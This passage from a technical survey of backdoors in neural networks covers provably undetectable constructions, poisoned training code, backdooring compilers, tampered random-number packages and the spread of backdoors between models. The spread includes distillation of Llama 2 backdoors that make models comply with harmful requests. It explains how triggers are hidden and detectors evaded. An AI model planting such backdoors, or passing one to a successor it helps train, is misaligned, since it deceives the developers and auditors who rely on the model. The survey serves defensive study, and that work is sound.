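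The theorem states that anyone can modify an efficient training algorithm for these networks so that it also produces a secret z, with

$$\text{statistical distance} \le \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{strength} \ge \tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta}\right).$$

The tildes mean that the formulas leave out constants and smaller factors. β is the largest factor by which the later layers stretch distances, divided by the smallest. Only the bound on strength relies on the lattice assumption. Both bounds improve as n/m grows, and the bound on strength improves exponentially.

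### The theorem at a finite size

As an example, take a network with n = 1,000 inputs and m = 50 rows in the first layer, and ignore the constants, which the proof does not specify:

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Typical entry of Az for a ±1 vector chosen without looking at A | √n | about 32 |
| Largest entry that the best known efficient attack leaves | √m | about 7 |
| Largest entry with the planted vector | √n / 2^(n/m) | about 0.00003 |
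| Bound on statistical distance | √((m/n) ln(n/m)) | about 0.39 |

The owner does more than 200,000 times better than the best known attack. But a distance of 0.39 would let an auditor with unlimited computing power judge correctly almost 70% of the time whether a single model has a backdoor. At this size, the proof does not establish that the backdoor is undetectable in any useful sense.

This bound is an upper limit, and the known tests do worse. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that again adds up the squares of all the weights. Fixing ⟨a, z⟩ near zero removes a little of the randomness in each row and lowers the expected total from 50,000 to 49,950. The standard deviation is about 316, so an auditor using this test would be right only about 53% of the time. The accuracy of the best possible test lies between that figure and the bound.

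The strength guarantee also shrinks at this size. The formula gives about 4,700 divided by β, and later layers can easily make β that large. The networks in the theorem use leaky ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small factor, commonly 0.01. Each use can increase β a hundredfold, so two uses can push the guarantee below 1. The backdoor might still be much stronger in practice, since the theorem allows for the worst case. The theorem covers deep networks only if n/m is large enough to compensate.

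### What rounding does to the gap

The proof assumes that the computer stores the weights as precisely as it needs to. Real formats round each weight slightly, and over 1,000 weights the errors add up in Az. A rough calculation for weights of ordinary size gives:

| Format of the weights | Significant bits | Typical rounding error in an entry of Az |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 24 | 0.0000008 |
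| 16-bit floating point | 11 | 0.007 |
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning | 8 | 0.05 |

With 32-bit weights, the planted entries stay near 0.00003. With 16-bit weights, the rounding error is much larger than the planted value, but at this size the total is still hundreds of times smaller than the 7 that an outsider can reach. The multiplication adds further errors, which grow with the size of the inputs.

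Rounding also limits the exponential strength. If n were 2,000 and m still 50, the theorem would allow planted entries about a trillionth the size of normal ones, but rounding to 32 bits would leave them at about a millionth. Rounding doesn't help the auditor detect planting, because she would have to compare the model with honest weights rounded in the same way, and rounding both cannot increase the distance between them.

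### Experiments with much smaller planted values

Bogdanov and colleagues tried several attacks on matrices with 100 columns and between 10 and 30 rows. They had planted vectors z for which Az had a length of a few ten-billionths. For the best vectors that three of the attacks found, Az was hundreds of millions of times longer. They tested a fourth attack, a well-known lattice method called LLL, on matrices with up to 50 columns. LLL can recover the secret if Az is too small, which limits how small the attacker can make it.

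These figures suggest that the secret is hard to find, but the planted values were far smaller than the theorem allows at this size. An honest matrix with 30 rows and 100 columns would almost certainly contain no vector that came so close to zero, so finding one by exhaustive search would prove that someone had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could find it, but they leave this open. The backdoor in these experiments is therefore statistically detectable, though it may be computationally undetectable.

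They also trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network turned each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places similar pictures close together. A simple classifier using these embeddings was right about 89% of the time, against at most 84% for linear models, so the constraints still allow useful learning. But the first layer reduced 784 numbers only to 256, so n/m was about 3. At that ratio, the theorem doesn't guarantee a small distance or a strength above 1.

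### Whether the secret gives its owner any advantage

An undetectable backdoor can still be of little use if it is weak. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their Fourier trigger changes an input far less than the adversarial examples that occur in any classifier. By a general geometric argument, those examples can require a distance of about √d for inputs of d numbers. Bogdanov and colleagues object that in this classifier, an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. By their measure, the backdoor's strength is below 1. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn and state it without proof.

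The formula for the cosine units makes the objection plausible. Adding a random vector of length ℓ to the input changes the number inside each cosine by a random amount. On average, the correlation between the old and new cosines is exp(−2π²ℓ²). For ℓ = ½ this is less than 1%, so the new answer should be close to a coin toss. In the Python implementation, the real key had a length of about 6.3. An outsider could probably change the answer by trying a few random vectors less than a tenth as long.

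The measurements by Collins and colleagues support the same conclusion. A false key succeeded 48.9% of the time, which they take as a sign that the backdoor responds only to the real key. But that rate also means that someone with no key could change the classifier's answer about half the time, and almost always with several attempts. With the real key, the owner can tell a customer in advance exactly what to change, without access to the model, and expect it to work on the first attempt.

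The ReLU construction has a similar weakness. In the example with λ = 2, adding the secret vector raised the average from 0.40 to 1.20. Adding any other vector of the same length at right angles to the input would raise it to about 0.89, even in a network without a backdoor. The secret helps only if the threshold lies between 0.89 and 1.20, well above the average for ordinary inputs.

The Fourier backdoor is still provably undetectable, but this weakens the claim that it gives the trainer a dangerous power, at least when the customer lets outsiders query the model. The 2026 construction avoids the problem because it also provably limits what an outsider can do.

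### What a near-collision permits

Adding z to an image once changes each pixel by a single step, which no one would see. In the Fashion-MNIST demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues added a large multiple of z, which covered a picture of a boot with visible noise. The noisy picture's embedding was still much closer to the original's than another boot's embedding was.

This could do harm wherever a system relies on different inputs having different outputs. If an alarm compares today's sensor readings with yesterday's, someone able to shift the readings along z might hide a real change. A system that searches for copies of a known image could report a match for a picture that a person would consider different. Bogdanov and colleagues describe these harms as false negatives and false positives.

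The owner has less control than Snoogle does in the bank example. He cannot choose the output or make a rejected application succeed. He also cannot make any two inputs he chooses collide, because colliding inputs must differ by a multiple of z. Whether a similar method could give more control is an open question.

A trainer could also use z to show that a model is his. If he published z, anyone could run the model on z and on an input of all zeros, and check that the outputs are nearly the same. But others could then present z as their own, so to show ownership more than once he would need to keep z secret and use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone knows a secret without revealing it.

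The second constraint rules out most ordinary classifiers, because a network that ends with ten classes has to compress its data again after the first layer. The theorem better fits models that produce embeddings. Like the 2022 constructions, it also requires that training leave the first layer unchanged, whereas training a modern image classifier usually changes every layer.

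## Extending undetectability to trained image classifiers

The backdoors in random first layers rely on the fact that the exact distribution of honest models' untrained weights is known. Trained weights follow no known distribution, so a proof about trained networks needs some other reference distribution of clean models.

Two papers from May 2026 deal with this differently. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Sarthak Choudhary and colleagues, creates a reference by adding random noise to a clean model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, by Marte Eggen and colleagues, uses no reference and offers a conjecture instead of a proof.

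### Adding noise to a clean model

Choudhary and colleagues' attack starts from an honestly trained classifier. Such a classifier usually has an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, followed by one or more fully connected layers, which turn the features into a score for each class. The classifier outputs the class with the highest score. The attack alters weight vectors in the fully connected layers and leaves the encoder unchanged.

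If w is one of these vectors in the clean model, the proof compares

$$\text{reference: } w + \eta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{backdoored: } w + \eta + \xi s.$$

Here η is normal noise with variance τ² in every coordinate, and s is a secret direction with only a few non-zero entries. The attacker draws a new random number ξ, with variance σ², for each vector. A trigger shifts the features along s, and the ξs terms pass the shift on until it raises the score of the attacker's target class. An ordinary image should have little component along s, so its scores should hardly change.

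Suppose that the auditor even knows the clean model's weights. She can subtract w and divide by τ, which leaves her with vectors drawn from one of two distributions:

$$N(0, I) \qquad\text{or}\qquad N(0,\; I + \theta\, s s^{\mathsf T}), \qquad \theta = \sigma^2/\tau^2.$$

Telling these apart is the sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) problem behind the 2022 ReLU construction. As with the random first layers, an efficient detector could be used to solve that problem, here by multiplying the vectors by τ, adding them to a clean classifier's weights, and running the detector on the result. If the attack alters several layers, the proof replaces them one at a time, and the detector's total advantage is at most the sum of its advantages at each step.

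The guarantee is weaker than those based on signatures because it ensures only that the advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, not that it becomes negligible. Choudhary and colleagues point out that known algorithms for sparse PCA are fast enough to rule out a negligible advantage.

### Results on nine combinations

Choudhary and colleagues tested a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18, and ViT-Small (a Vision Transformer, which applies the transformer architecture to patches of an image). They trained each network on CIFAR-10, SVHN (ten classes of digits), and GTSRB (43 classes of traffic signs), with ten runs per combination. The trigger could change each pixel value by up to 24 on a scale of 0 to 255.

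| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, backdoored | Trigger success, backdoored | Trigger success, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 1.8% |
| | ViT-Small | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 18.8% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 29.0% |
| | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 0.9% |
| | ViT-Small | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 0.4% |
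| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 12.4% |
| | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 2.8% |
| | ViT-Small | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 1.2% |

The paper's summary reports an accuracy loss of 1.5 to 8.5 points, but the measured losses range from 0.2 to 9.1. The attack works best on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, the success rate varied widely from run to run, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points.

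They then ran three published detectors on the backdoored and reference models. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that pushes images into each class, and flags the model if one class needs an unusually small change. FeatureRE searches for changes in the network's internal features, and UNICORN combines both approaches.

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Reference models flagged | Mean advantage |
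|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 | 0.21 |

The overall mean advantage is 0.12. This figure averages the absolute difference in each combination, so with only ten models of each kind, guessing would also score above zero. That probably explains the 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, which flagged almost equal numbers of each kind. UNICORN seems to have detected some difference between the two kinds, with an advantage of 0.50 on two of the nine combinations, but its advantage was at most 0.10 on five others.

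### Are the reference models clean?

Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must return the same result for two models that classify every input identically. They state that a reference model classifies every input as the original does, so if the original is clean, the reference is clean too.

The formal assumption is that the leading score is ahead by some margin γ on nearly all inputs drawn from ordinary data. This can't hold for every input, because a network's scores change continuously as its input changes, so the scores for "deer" and "horse" are equal at the boundary between them. However small γ is, the lead is smaller still at inputs close enough to the boundary, and a little noise there can change the answer.

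The appendix tests this. The reference and the original gave the same answer on 97.17% to 99.97% of test images, and disagreed most for the ConvNet on CIFAR-10. With a margin of 1, the assumption held for at least 98.7% of test images on ViT-Small, but for as few as 89.6% on ResNet-18.

A few changed answers near a boundary hardly matter for ordinary images, but they could matter for a backdoor, which acts on triggered images that could all lie close to a boundary. The lemma meant to exclude a backdoor in the reference does not address this case, because it averages over ordinary data and its margin assumption does not cover triggered images. Agreement on ordinary inputs cannot show that a model is clean either, since a well-made backdoored model agrees with the original on nearly all of them.

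It seems reasonable to treat the reference models as clean, though the lemma does not prove that they are. In the experiments, each trigger worked about as often on the reference as on the original, and the averages never differed by more than 0.8 points. There is also no particular reason to expect noise drawn independently of the trigger to make it more effective.

### The loss of accuracy

The drop in accuracy is a bigger problem for the claim of undetectability. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 reference models averaged 86.8% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while the backdoored ones averaged 78.3% with a standard deviation of 4.3. If accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the auditor can get an advantage of about 0.94 by calling every model below 85% backdoored. The best of the three detectors had an advantage of 0.30 on the same dataset and architecture.

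This test is much less useful for ViT-Small, which lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy. The auditor also has to know how accurate an honest model would be, and further training can close the gap. One pass over about 500 clean images brought the backdoored ConvNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.1% back to 79.1%. But the proof is supposed to cover every efficient test, including a simple accuracy check before any further training.

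The explanation is in the strength of the planted signal. The theorem requires θ to be far below k√(ln d / N), where k is the number of non-zero entries in s, d is the length of each weight vector and N is the number of vectors altered. Dividing both sides by k allows a direct comparison with the values in the appendix:

| Network | d | k | N | Theorem needs θ/k far below | θ/k in the experiments |
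|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 4,096 | 32 | 39 | 0.46 | 128–512 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 22 | 10 | 0.79 | 419–1,164 |
| ViT-Small | 384 | 19 | 10 | 0.77 | 337–660 |

The planted signals are hundreds of times too strong for the theorem to apply, and in some cases more than a thousand. Choudhary and colleagues observe that θ/k does not rise with d across the three networks, which they call compatible with a requirement about what happens as d grows. Even if it is, the theorem does not guarantee that the backdoors in the networks they tested are undetectable.

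An auditor with the original weights could see the difference directly. In the ResNet-18 models, the planted part of each altered vector has on average 18 to 50 times the squared length of the noise. The changes would lie almost entirely along one direction, and ordinary principal component analysis would find it. Her task would be harder without the original weights, which the three detectors did not have. The experiments don't show whether any trigger would still work with a signal weak enough for the theorem to apply.

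The secret direction also differs from the one in the proof. Sparse PCA is believed to be hard when the direction is random, but in the experiments the direction depended partly on how the encoder responded to the trigger. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this response varies unpredictably from one run to the next, which is plausible but is an extra assumption.

### Is noise a fair comparison?

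Eggen and colleagues object to the reference on other grounds. Trainers do not normally add noise to the last layers of a finished network, so the noisy models are not a naturally occurring distribution. A detector that recognised the noise would flag the reference and the backdoored model equally often, so its advantage would be zero by Choudhary and colleagues' definition even though it would catch the attack.

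Choudhary and colleagues had anticipated the point. They hold that whether a model has a backdoor depends only on how it classifies inputs. If the reference models have no backdoor, flagging them is a false alarm, regardless of who made them or how odd their weights look. They describe their approach as the usual way to prove an impossibility in cryptography, which is to find two cases that require different verdicts but that no efficient method can tell apart.

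This is a good answer if the detector has to be right about every possible set of weights, but a bank buying a classifier doesn't have to be. It can insist on weights as they come out of training and reject any model with unexplained noise, even if the noise is harmless. The same problem arose with obfuscated networks, where a customer could refuse clean and backdoored models alike. Bogdanov and colleagues call the honest models in the obfuscation work contrived compared with their own.

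The objection matters in practice only if an auditor can recognise noise in trained weights without a copy of the originals. Neither group tested whether one can.

Eggen and colleagues also criticize the proof for depending on ReLUs, which many modern networks have replaced with smoother functions. This dependence affects whether the planted signal passes from one altered layer to the next, not whether an auditor can detect it. It hardly matters for the ResNet-18 and ViT-Small tests, in which the attack altered only the final layer.

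### Amplifying a direction the network has learned

The alternative is to use a direction the network has already learned, which adds no foreign noise. A network that can tell deer from horses must represent the difference in its activations, and a simple linear classifier trained on those activations can find a direction that separates the two. Eggen and colleagues take such a direction, keep only its largest entries and increase the variance of the weights along it. They make this change in an additional linear layer, then multiply that layer into the output layer. The delivered network therefore keeps its standard architecture and differs from the clean version only in its output weights.

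They express detection as a hypothesis test. The auditor receives one set of weights and must decide whether it came from the distribution of clean trained networks or from a version with extra variance along the chosen direction. Both distributions are unknown. They conjecture that for some settings no practical test can reject the clean hypothesis often enough to be useful, mainly because training itself produces a few directions with unusually high variance. Random matrix theory gives the range of variances to expect from pure noise, but a direction outside that range could be either a planted signal or something the network learned from its training images.

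The conjecture has a different basis from the 2022 proofs. Sparse PCA is hard because the auditor doesn't know which direction to examine. Here, Eggen and colleagues concede that she can estimate the direction and may know how strongly the attacker amplified it, but she doesn't know how much variance is normal along it. She might find out by training networks without backdoors and measuring them, but the conjecture assumes that she has neither the means nor the full training data. It therefore depends more on her limited resources than on a hard computational problem, and it might not hold against an auditor who could train those networks.

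### How much the amplification adds

Eggen and colleagues tested ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and on three sets of medical images: BloodMNIST (blood cells), DermaMNIST (skin lesions) and PathMNIST (tissue). For each network and dataset, they chose two pairs of classes at random and tried to make the network classify images of one class in the pair as the other. They repeated each experiment ten times.

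The triggers worked on 85% to 100% of images, with an average of 93% over the sixteen experiments. But the same triggers also worked on clean networks 53% of the time on average. Six of the sixteen show the range:

| Network | Change of class | Trigger success, clean | Trigger success, backdoored | Overall accuracy, clean | Overall accuracy, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 0% | 89% | 99% | 99% |
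| ResNet-18 | Basophil to eosinophil | 19% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| ResNet-18 | Ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 94% | 91% |
| ResNet-18 | Background to debris (tissue) | 53% | 85% | 93% | 84% |
| ViT | Car to truck | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| ViT | Fat to background (tissue) | 96% | 100% | 94% | 94% |

In the blood-cell experiments, nearly all of the effect comes from the altered weights. In the last two rows, the altered weights add almost nothing, since the trigger is an adversarial example that also works on an untouched network. Even these comparisons may overstate the backdoor's effect, because the triggers were designed for the backdoored networks. A trigger designed for the clean network might work better on it than the clean column shows.

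The paper calls the loss of accuracy negligible. This is fair for most of the Vision Transformer results, where the largest loss was three points, but ResNet-18 lost up to nine. In further tests on one blood-cell pair, amplification at a quarter of the usual strength caused no measurable loss, and the trigger still worked 88% of the time. At ten times the usual strength, the trigger always worked, but accuracy fell from 98% to 81%. Weaker amplification should also be harder to detect, though Eggen and colleagues have no rule for how weak it must be.

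They tried several defences, and stopped each before it cost more than five points of accuracy:

- Pruning, which removes weights, left success rates of 44% to 100%.
- Clipping, which limits how large any weight can be, left 35% to 100%.
- Adding noise to the weights left 55% to 100%.

They also continued training for five epochs and report that the backdoor kept a high success rate. They conclude that no defence neutralised it without making the network unusable, but some of their figures suggest otherwise. For one pair of blood-cell classes, clipping reduced the trigger's success on ResNet-18 from 90% to 54%, while accuracy fell only from 97% to 96%. The same trigger worked 49% of the time on the clean network, so clipping had removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect. For one pair of tissue classes, clipping reduced success from 88% to 35%, compared with 27% on the clean network.

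Neural Cleanse did not identify the target class in any of the sixteen experiments. SmoothInv, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from a single image, produced triggers that worked for many classes, so it did not single out the target class either. Neither method performs the test that the conjecture is about, which measures the variance of the weights along a direction that separates two classes.

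### The constructions compared

Bogdanov and colleagues say both attacks target more practical settings than their own work does, with computational or empirical support rather than a statistical guarantee. The table lists them with the earlier constructions. "Weights" means that the auditor sees the architecture and every weight.

| Construction | Auditor's access | Assumption | Models covered | Undetectability |
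|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | Queries only | One-way functions | Any classifier | Proved |
| Random cosine layer (2022) | Weights | Lattice problems are hard | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | Proved |
| Random ReLU layer (2022) | Weights | Planted clique is hard | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | Proof sketched; advantage not negligible |
| Obfuscated signature check (2024) | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation | Trained networks, if honest trainers also obfuscate | Proved |
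| Obfuscated language model (2024) | Weights | The same, plus a way to hide a message in a prompt | Language models, if honest trainers also obfuscate | Proved, given such a way |
| Cryptographic circuit in a transformer (2024) | Weights | The cryptographic function is secure | Language models | Not achieved; only the trigger is hidden |
| Compressing random first layer (2026) | Weights and unlimited computing power | None; a lattice assumption protects the secret | Deep networks that meet three constraints | Proved, up to a distance of about √(m/n) |
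| Direction masked by noise (2026) | Weights, including the original model's | Sparse PCA is hard | Trained classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Proved against noisy models only; tested networks fall outside the theorem |
| Amplified learned direction (2026) | Weights, but no clean model | No standard assumption | Tested on ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer | Conjectured |

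## How backdoors enter a training pipeline and whether they reach the next model

Most of the model backdoors described so far require the attacker to train the model or edit its weights afterwards. An attacker can also tamper with the software that an honest trainer uses: the training program, the compiler that prepares the finished model for a particular chip, or the library that supplies random numbers. This can plant a backdoor while the source code, the data or the weights look clean.

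Thompson's compiler also copied its backdoor into the compiler that replaced it. Developers now use existing models to help make new ones, so a model's backdoor might spread to its successors in a similar way.

### Poisoned training code

Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the code that computes the loss. The attack is called blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the running program or the finished model. He knows only the task, the general kind of data and the likely architectures.

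The altered code copies the training examples as they arrive, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the attacker's chosen label. It computes one loss for the originals and another for the copies, then returns their weighted sum. The rest of the program runs as before, so gradient descent trains the model on both the original task and the backdoor.

The attacker cannot choose the weighting in advance, because the right balance depends on data he has not seen. The code therefore works it out during training. For each loss ℓᵢ, it computes the gradient ∇ℓᵢ, which gives the effect of each weight on that loss, and then solves

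$$\min_{\alpha}\; \Bigl\lVert \sum_i \alpha_i \nabla \ell_i \Bigr\rVert^2 \qquad\text{with}\qquad \alpha_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

The attacker can include a third loss that penalises whatever a known detector looks for.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used this method to give an ImageNet classifier a backdoor triggered by changing a single pixel. Another backdoor made a face-counting model identify particular people instead. A third made a classifier label every review containing a certain name as positive, so the attacker did not have to alter the review.

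The stored data remain clean because the poisoned copies exist only while the program runs. To find the attack, an auditor would have to read the training source code, where the extra loss is visible. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov accepted that a careful reader would find it, but they doubted that anyone was reading carefully. In 2020, three of the most popular code repositories for PyTorch, a widely used framework for training neural networks, tested only the shape of the loss, not its value.

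### Compilers for neural networks

Trained models often go through a compiler that translates them into fast instructions for a phone or graphics card. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) cites Thompson's lecture as a precedent and describes an altered version of TVM, a common compiler of this kind, that adds a backdoor to the model it is compiling.

TVM first represents the model as a graph of operations. The altered version of TVM adds a branch that checks the input for a trigger, and a switch that replaces the model's output if the trigger is found. For images, the trigger is a 10-by-10-pixel patch. Each colour value in the patch either equals a fixed value or differs from it by one step, and a secret 300-bit pattern determines which. For text, the secret is the pattern of gaps between repeated uses of a word such as "and". In tests, the trigger worked every time, and the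 models' accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change.

The training data, training code, architecture and original weights contain no sign of this backdoor, because the compiler adds it later. An auditor would have to inspect the compiler or the compiled model. Clifford and colleagues examined an infected copy of the language model BERT with a tool for reading binaries. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a program of tens of thousands of lines. Three new functions had revealing names, but an attacker who distributed compiled models could remove the names. Clifford and colleagues consider detection feasible only for someone who already knows exactly how the attack works.

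They also claim that nobody could find the trigger by querying the model. This is convincing for images, which allow 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, but much less so for text. Their text example uses seven gaps of up to nine words or word fragments, which allows 9⁷ patterns, or about 4.8 million. An auditor who knew the scheme could try them all.

If TVM's published source is clean and only the installed copy is infected, the auditor can rebuild TVM with tools she trusts, compile the model again and check that the result exactly matches the original compiled model, provided that compilation is deterministic. She can't use a different neural-network compiler for this check, because even uninfected compilers produce code whose arithmetic differs slightly.

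### A backdoor that appears after honest compilation

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, exploited those differences in arithmetic without modifying the compiler. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Neural-network compilers reorder and merge operations to save time. In a small example, TVM replaced ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2. Across three compilers, the original and compiled models' outputs differed by less than about a millionth, and both models classified every sampled image the same way.

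The attacker prepares a model in which this tiny difference decides the answer:

1. He splits the model at its first nonlinear layer and designs a trigger that pushes the values reaching this layer above those for ordinary images.
2. He compares the values that a triggered image produces before and after compilation, and sets a threshold between them. Only a triggered image in the compiled model exceeds it.
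3. He retrains the later layers to choose his target class when a value passes the threshold and to answer correctly otherwise.

Chen and colleagues tested six models with three compilers on two kinds of hardware. Before compilation, the trigger succeeded no more often than chance, and four published detectors found no backdoor. After compilation, the trigger succeeded every time, and the models' predictions on ordinary images were unchanged.

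Inspecting the compiler would not help here, because it contains no malicious code. The auditor has to test the compiled model, preferably on the hardware that will run it. This is harder than testing the original, because many methods of searching for triggers rely on gradients, and a compiled model usually lacks the functions for computing them.

Chen and colleagues also searched 100 popular Hugging Face models for inputs whose predicted class changed after compilation, and found some in 31 of the models. They call these inputs natural triggers, although nobody planted them or holds a secret key. The model's two highest scores on such an input are almost equal, so rounding determines which is higher. The result is evidence that an audit of the uncompiled model does not fully cover the compiled one. It is weaker evidence that popular models contain backdoors.

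### Tampered random numbers

A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. If the later steps add no new randomness, the initial noise and the user's prompt determine the image. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious package that replaces the function supplying this noise with one that returns numbers chosen by the attacker. When a user entered the prompt the attacker had prepared for, three versions of Stable Diffusion reproduced the attacker's image exactly in all 100 trials. With other prompts, the noise only made the result somewhat more like that image.

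The model file is identical to the official release, so an auditor would have to inspect the packages installed on the machine. You et al. call the attack inherently undetectable, but this holds at most for checks on the model, its prompts and its pictures. The simplest test of a random number generator is to call it twice, and a function that always returns the same numbers fails that test.

The proposed remedy is a hardware device that derives random numbers from quantum processes. It worked, probably because the new numbers bypassed the tampered function, so numbers from an ordinary generator on a clean machine should work equally well.

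### A library that supplies altered initial weights

The attack by You and colleagues tampered with random numbers used to generate images, whereas the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues depend on the random numbers that set a model's first layer. An attacker could combine the two ideas by compromising a library that supplies initial weights, so that anyone who used the library to train a model would unknowingly plant the backdoor. This is an inference from the theorems, and none of the three groups demonstrated it.

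*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) lists a December 2022 incident in which someone hijacked a package that PyTorch's experimental builds depended on.

The trainer's own code and data would be clean, and under the theorems, inspecting the weights would not reveal the backdoor. An auditor would have to examine the library as installed. Reading its source might not be enough, because a compiler with a trusting-trust backdoor could insert the alteration when it built the library. The auditor could also use a clean library to redraw the first layer from the recorded random seed and compare the result with the model's first layer.

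The library would plant the backdoor in each new model independently of the previous one, so replacing a backdoored model would not remove the backdoor as long as the trainer kept using the same library. But the attack has several limits.

The theorems cover only models whose first layer keeps its random values. If training adjusts that layer, gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to each weight vector. Those inputs are generally not at right angles to the secret, so training would tend to disturb the precise values that both constructions need.

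With the Fourier construction, an attacker who supplies many models could use the same secret for all of them, because the lattice assumption holds no matter how many weight vectors an efficient auditor collects. But the library would have to contain the secret, so anyone who read it could use the backdoor.

In Bogdanov and colleagues' construction, reusing one secret across models would expose it. Each model's first layer gives the auditor m equations that the secret z almost satisfies, and z has n unknown entries. In the earlier example, n was 1,000 and m was 50, so slightly more than twenty models would give her more equations than unknowns. Honest layers would then have no near-solution in common, and she could find the z shared by backdoored layers with ordinary linear algebra. To avoid this, the attacker would need a different z for each model and some way of learning which one the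 library had used.

### What a model needs to infect its successor

A tool carries a trusting-trust attack if the build uses an existing copy of it, that copy changes its replacement, and the replacement does the same job in later builds. There are four obvious ways for one model to contribute to the next:

| Route | What the old model supplies | How the backdoor could get into the new model | What would carry it further |
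|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning from a shared base | Its weights | Developers copy the weights and adjust them | Later versions also start from these weights |
| Distillation | Its answers, or its probabilities for each answer | The student learns the backdoor while imitating the teacher | The student teaches the next model |
| Synthetic training data | Text that it has written | The text carries traces of the behaviour | The new model writes the next set of data |
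| Writing training code | Part of the training program | The code plants the backdoor | The new model adds the same code to its successor's program |

All four meet the first condition whenever developers use a model in that way. The main difficulty is the second condition, whether the old model passes on its backdoor.

Fine-tuning is the simplest way for a backdoor to reach the next model, because the new model starts as a copy of the old one. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, cite earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training. The backdoor carries over because developers copy the model, not because the model does anything to its successor. This copying stops when developers train a new base model from random weights.

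A backdoor in a network's architecture can survive even retraining from scratch. Someone who writes the code that defines the network can add a branch that detects a trigger and overrides the answer. Since the branch does not depend on learned weights, it works again after each retraining. Childress and colleagues report that Langford and colleagues gave such a network new random weights and trained it on clean data, and its trigger still worked 96.2% of the time. After the same treatment, the trigger for an ordinary backdoor in the weights worked less than 2% of the time. An auditor can find the branch by reading the architecture, but only 37% of the professional reviewers in Langford and colleagues' study noticed one.

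### Why ordinary answers need not contain the backdoor

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate an existing model, the teacher. This doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, and the developer usually chooses the questions the teacher answers.

Suppose the teacher contains the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues. If none of the developer's questions contains a valid signature, the student's training data will be the same as if the clean original had produced it, so the student cannot learn the backdoor. The attacker could slip signed inputs into the questions, but Kaneko's result suggests that the student still could not learn a cryptographic check from examples.

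This backdoor doesn't affect the model's ordinary answers, so someone who can only query the model can't detect it, and a new model trained on those answers won't inherit it. Simpler backdoors change ordinary answers slightly, so a new model could in principle pick up some of the backdoor's behaviour from them.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, measured how much does leak. They took Llama 2 language models with six existing backdoors, each of which made the model comply with harmful requests that it should refuse. A clean Llama 2 model then learned to match each teacher's probabilities on Alpaca, a public set of instructions that contained almost no triggers. The table gives the share of 300 harmful requests that each model answered:

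| Trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Any one of several rare words | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Several unusual words together | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| A particular topic | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| "SUDO" at the end of the request | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

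The trigger never raised the student's rate by more than three percentage points. Some of these backdoors were weak even in the teacher, but the last one worked 93% of the time there and still hardly reached the student. *INK* (2023) similarly reports that four standard image backdoors mostly failed after distillation.

### Triggers made of common words

De Muri and colleagues then designed a backdoor to survive distillation. Its trigger is three words that are each common in the instructions but rarely occur together. The teacher normally gives the unwanted answer only when all three are present, but each word alone makes that answer slightly more probable. Someone reading the teacher's replies would see nothing wrong, but the student learns from the full set of probabilities and picks up the small shifts.

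They tested one version that made the model comply with harmful requests and another that made it reply in French:

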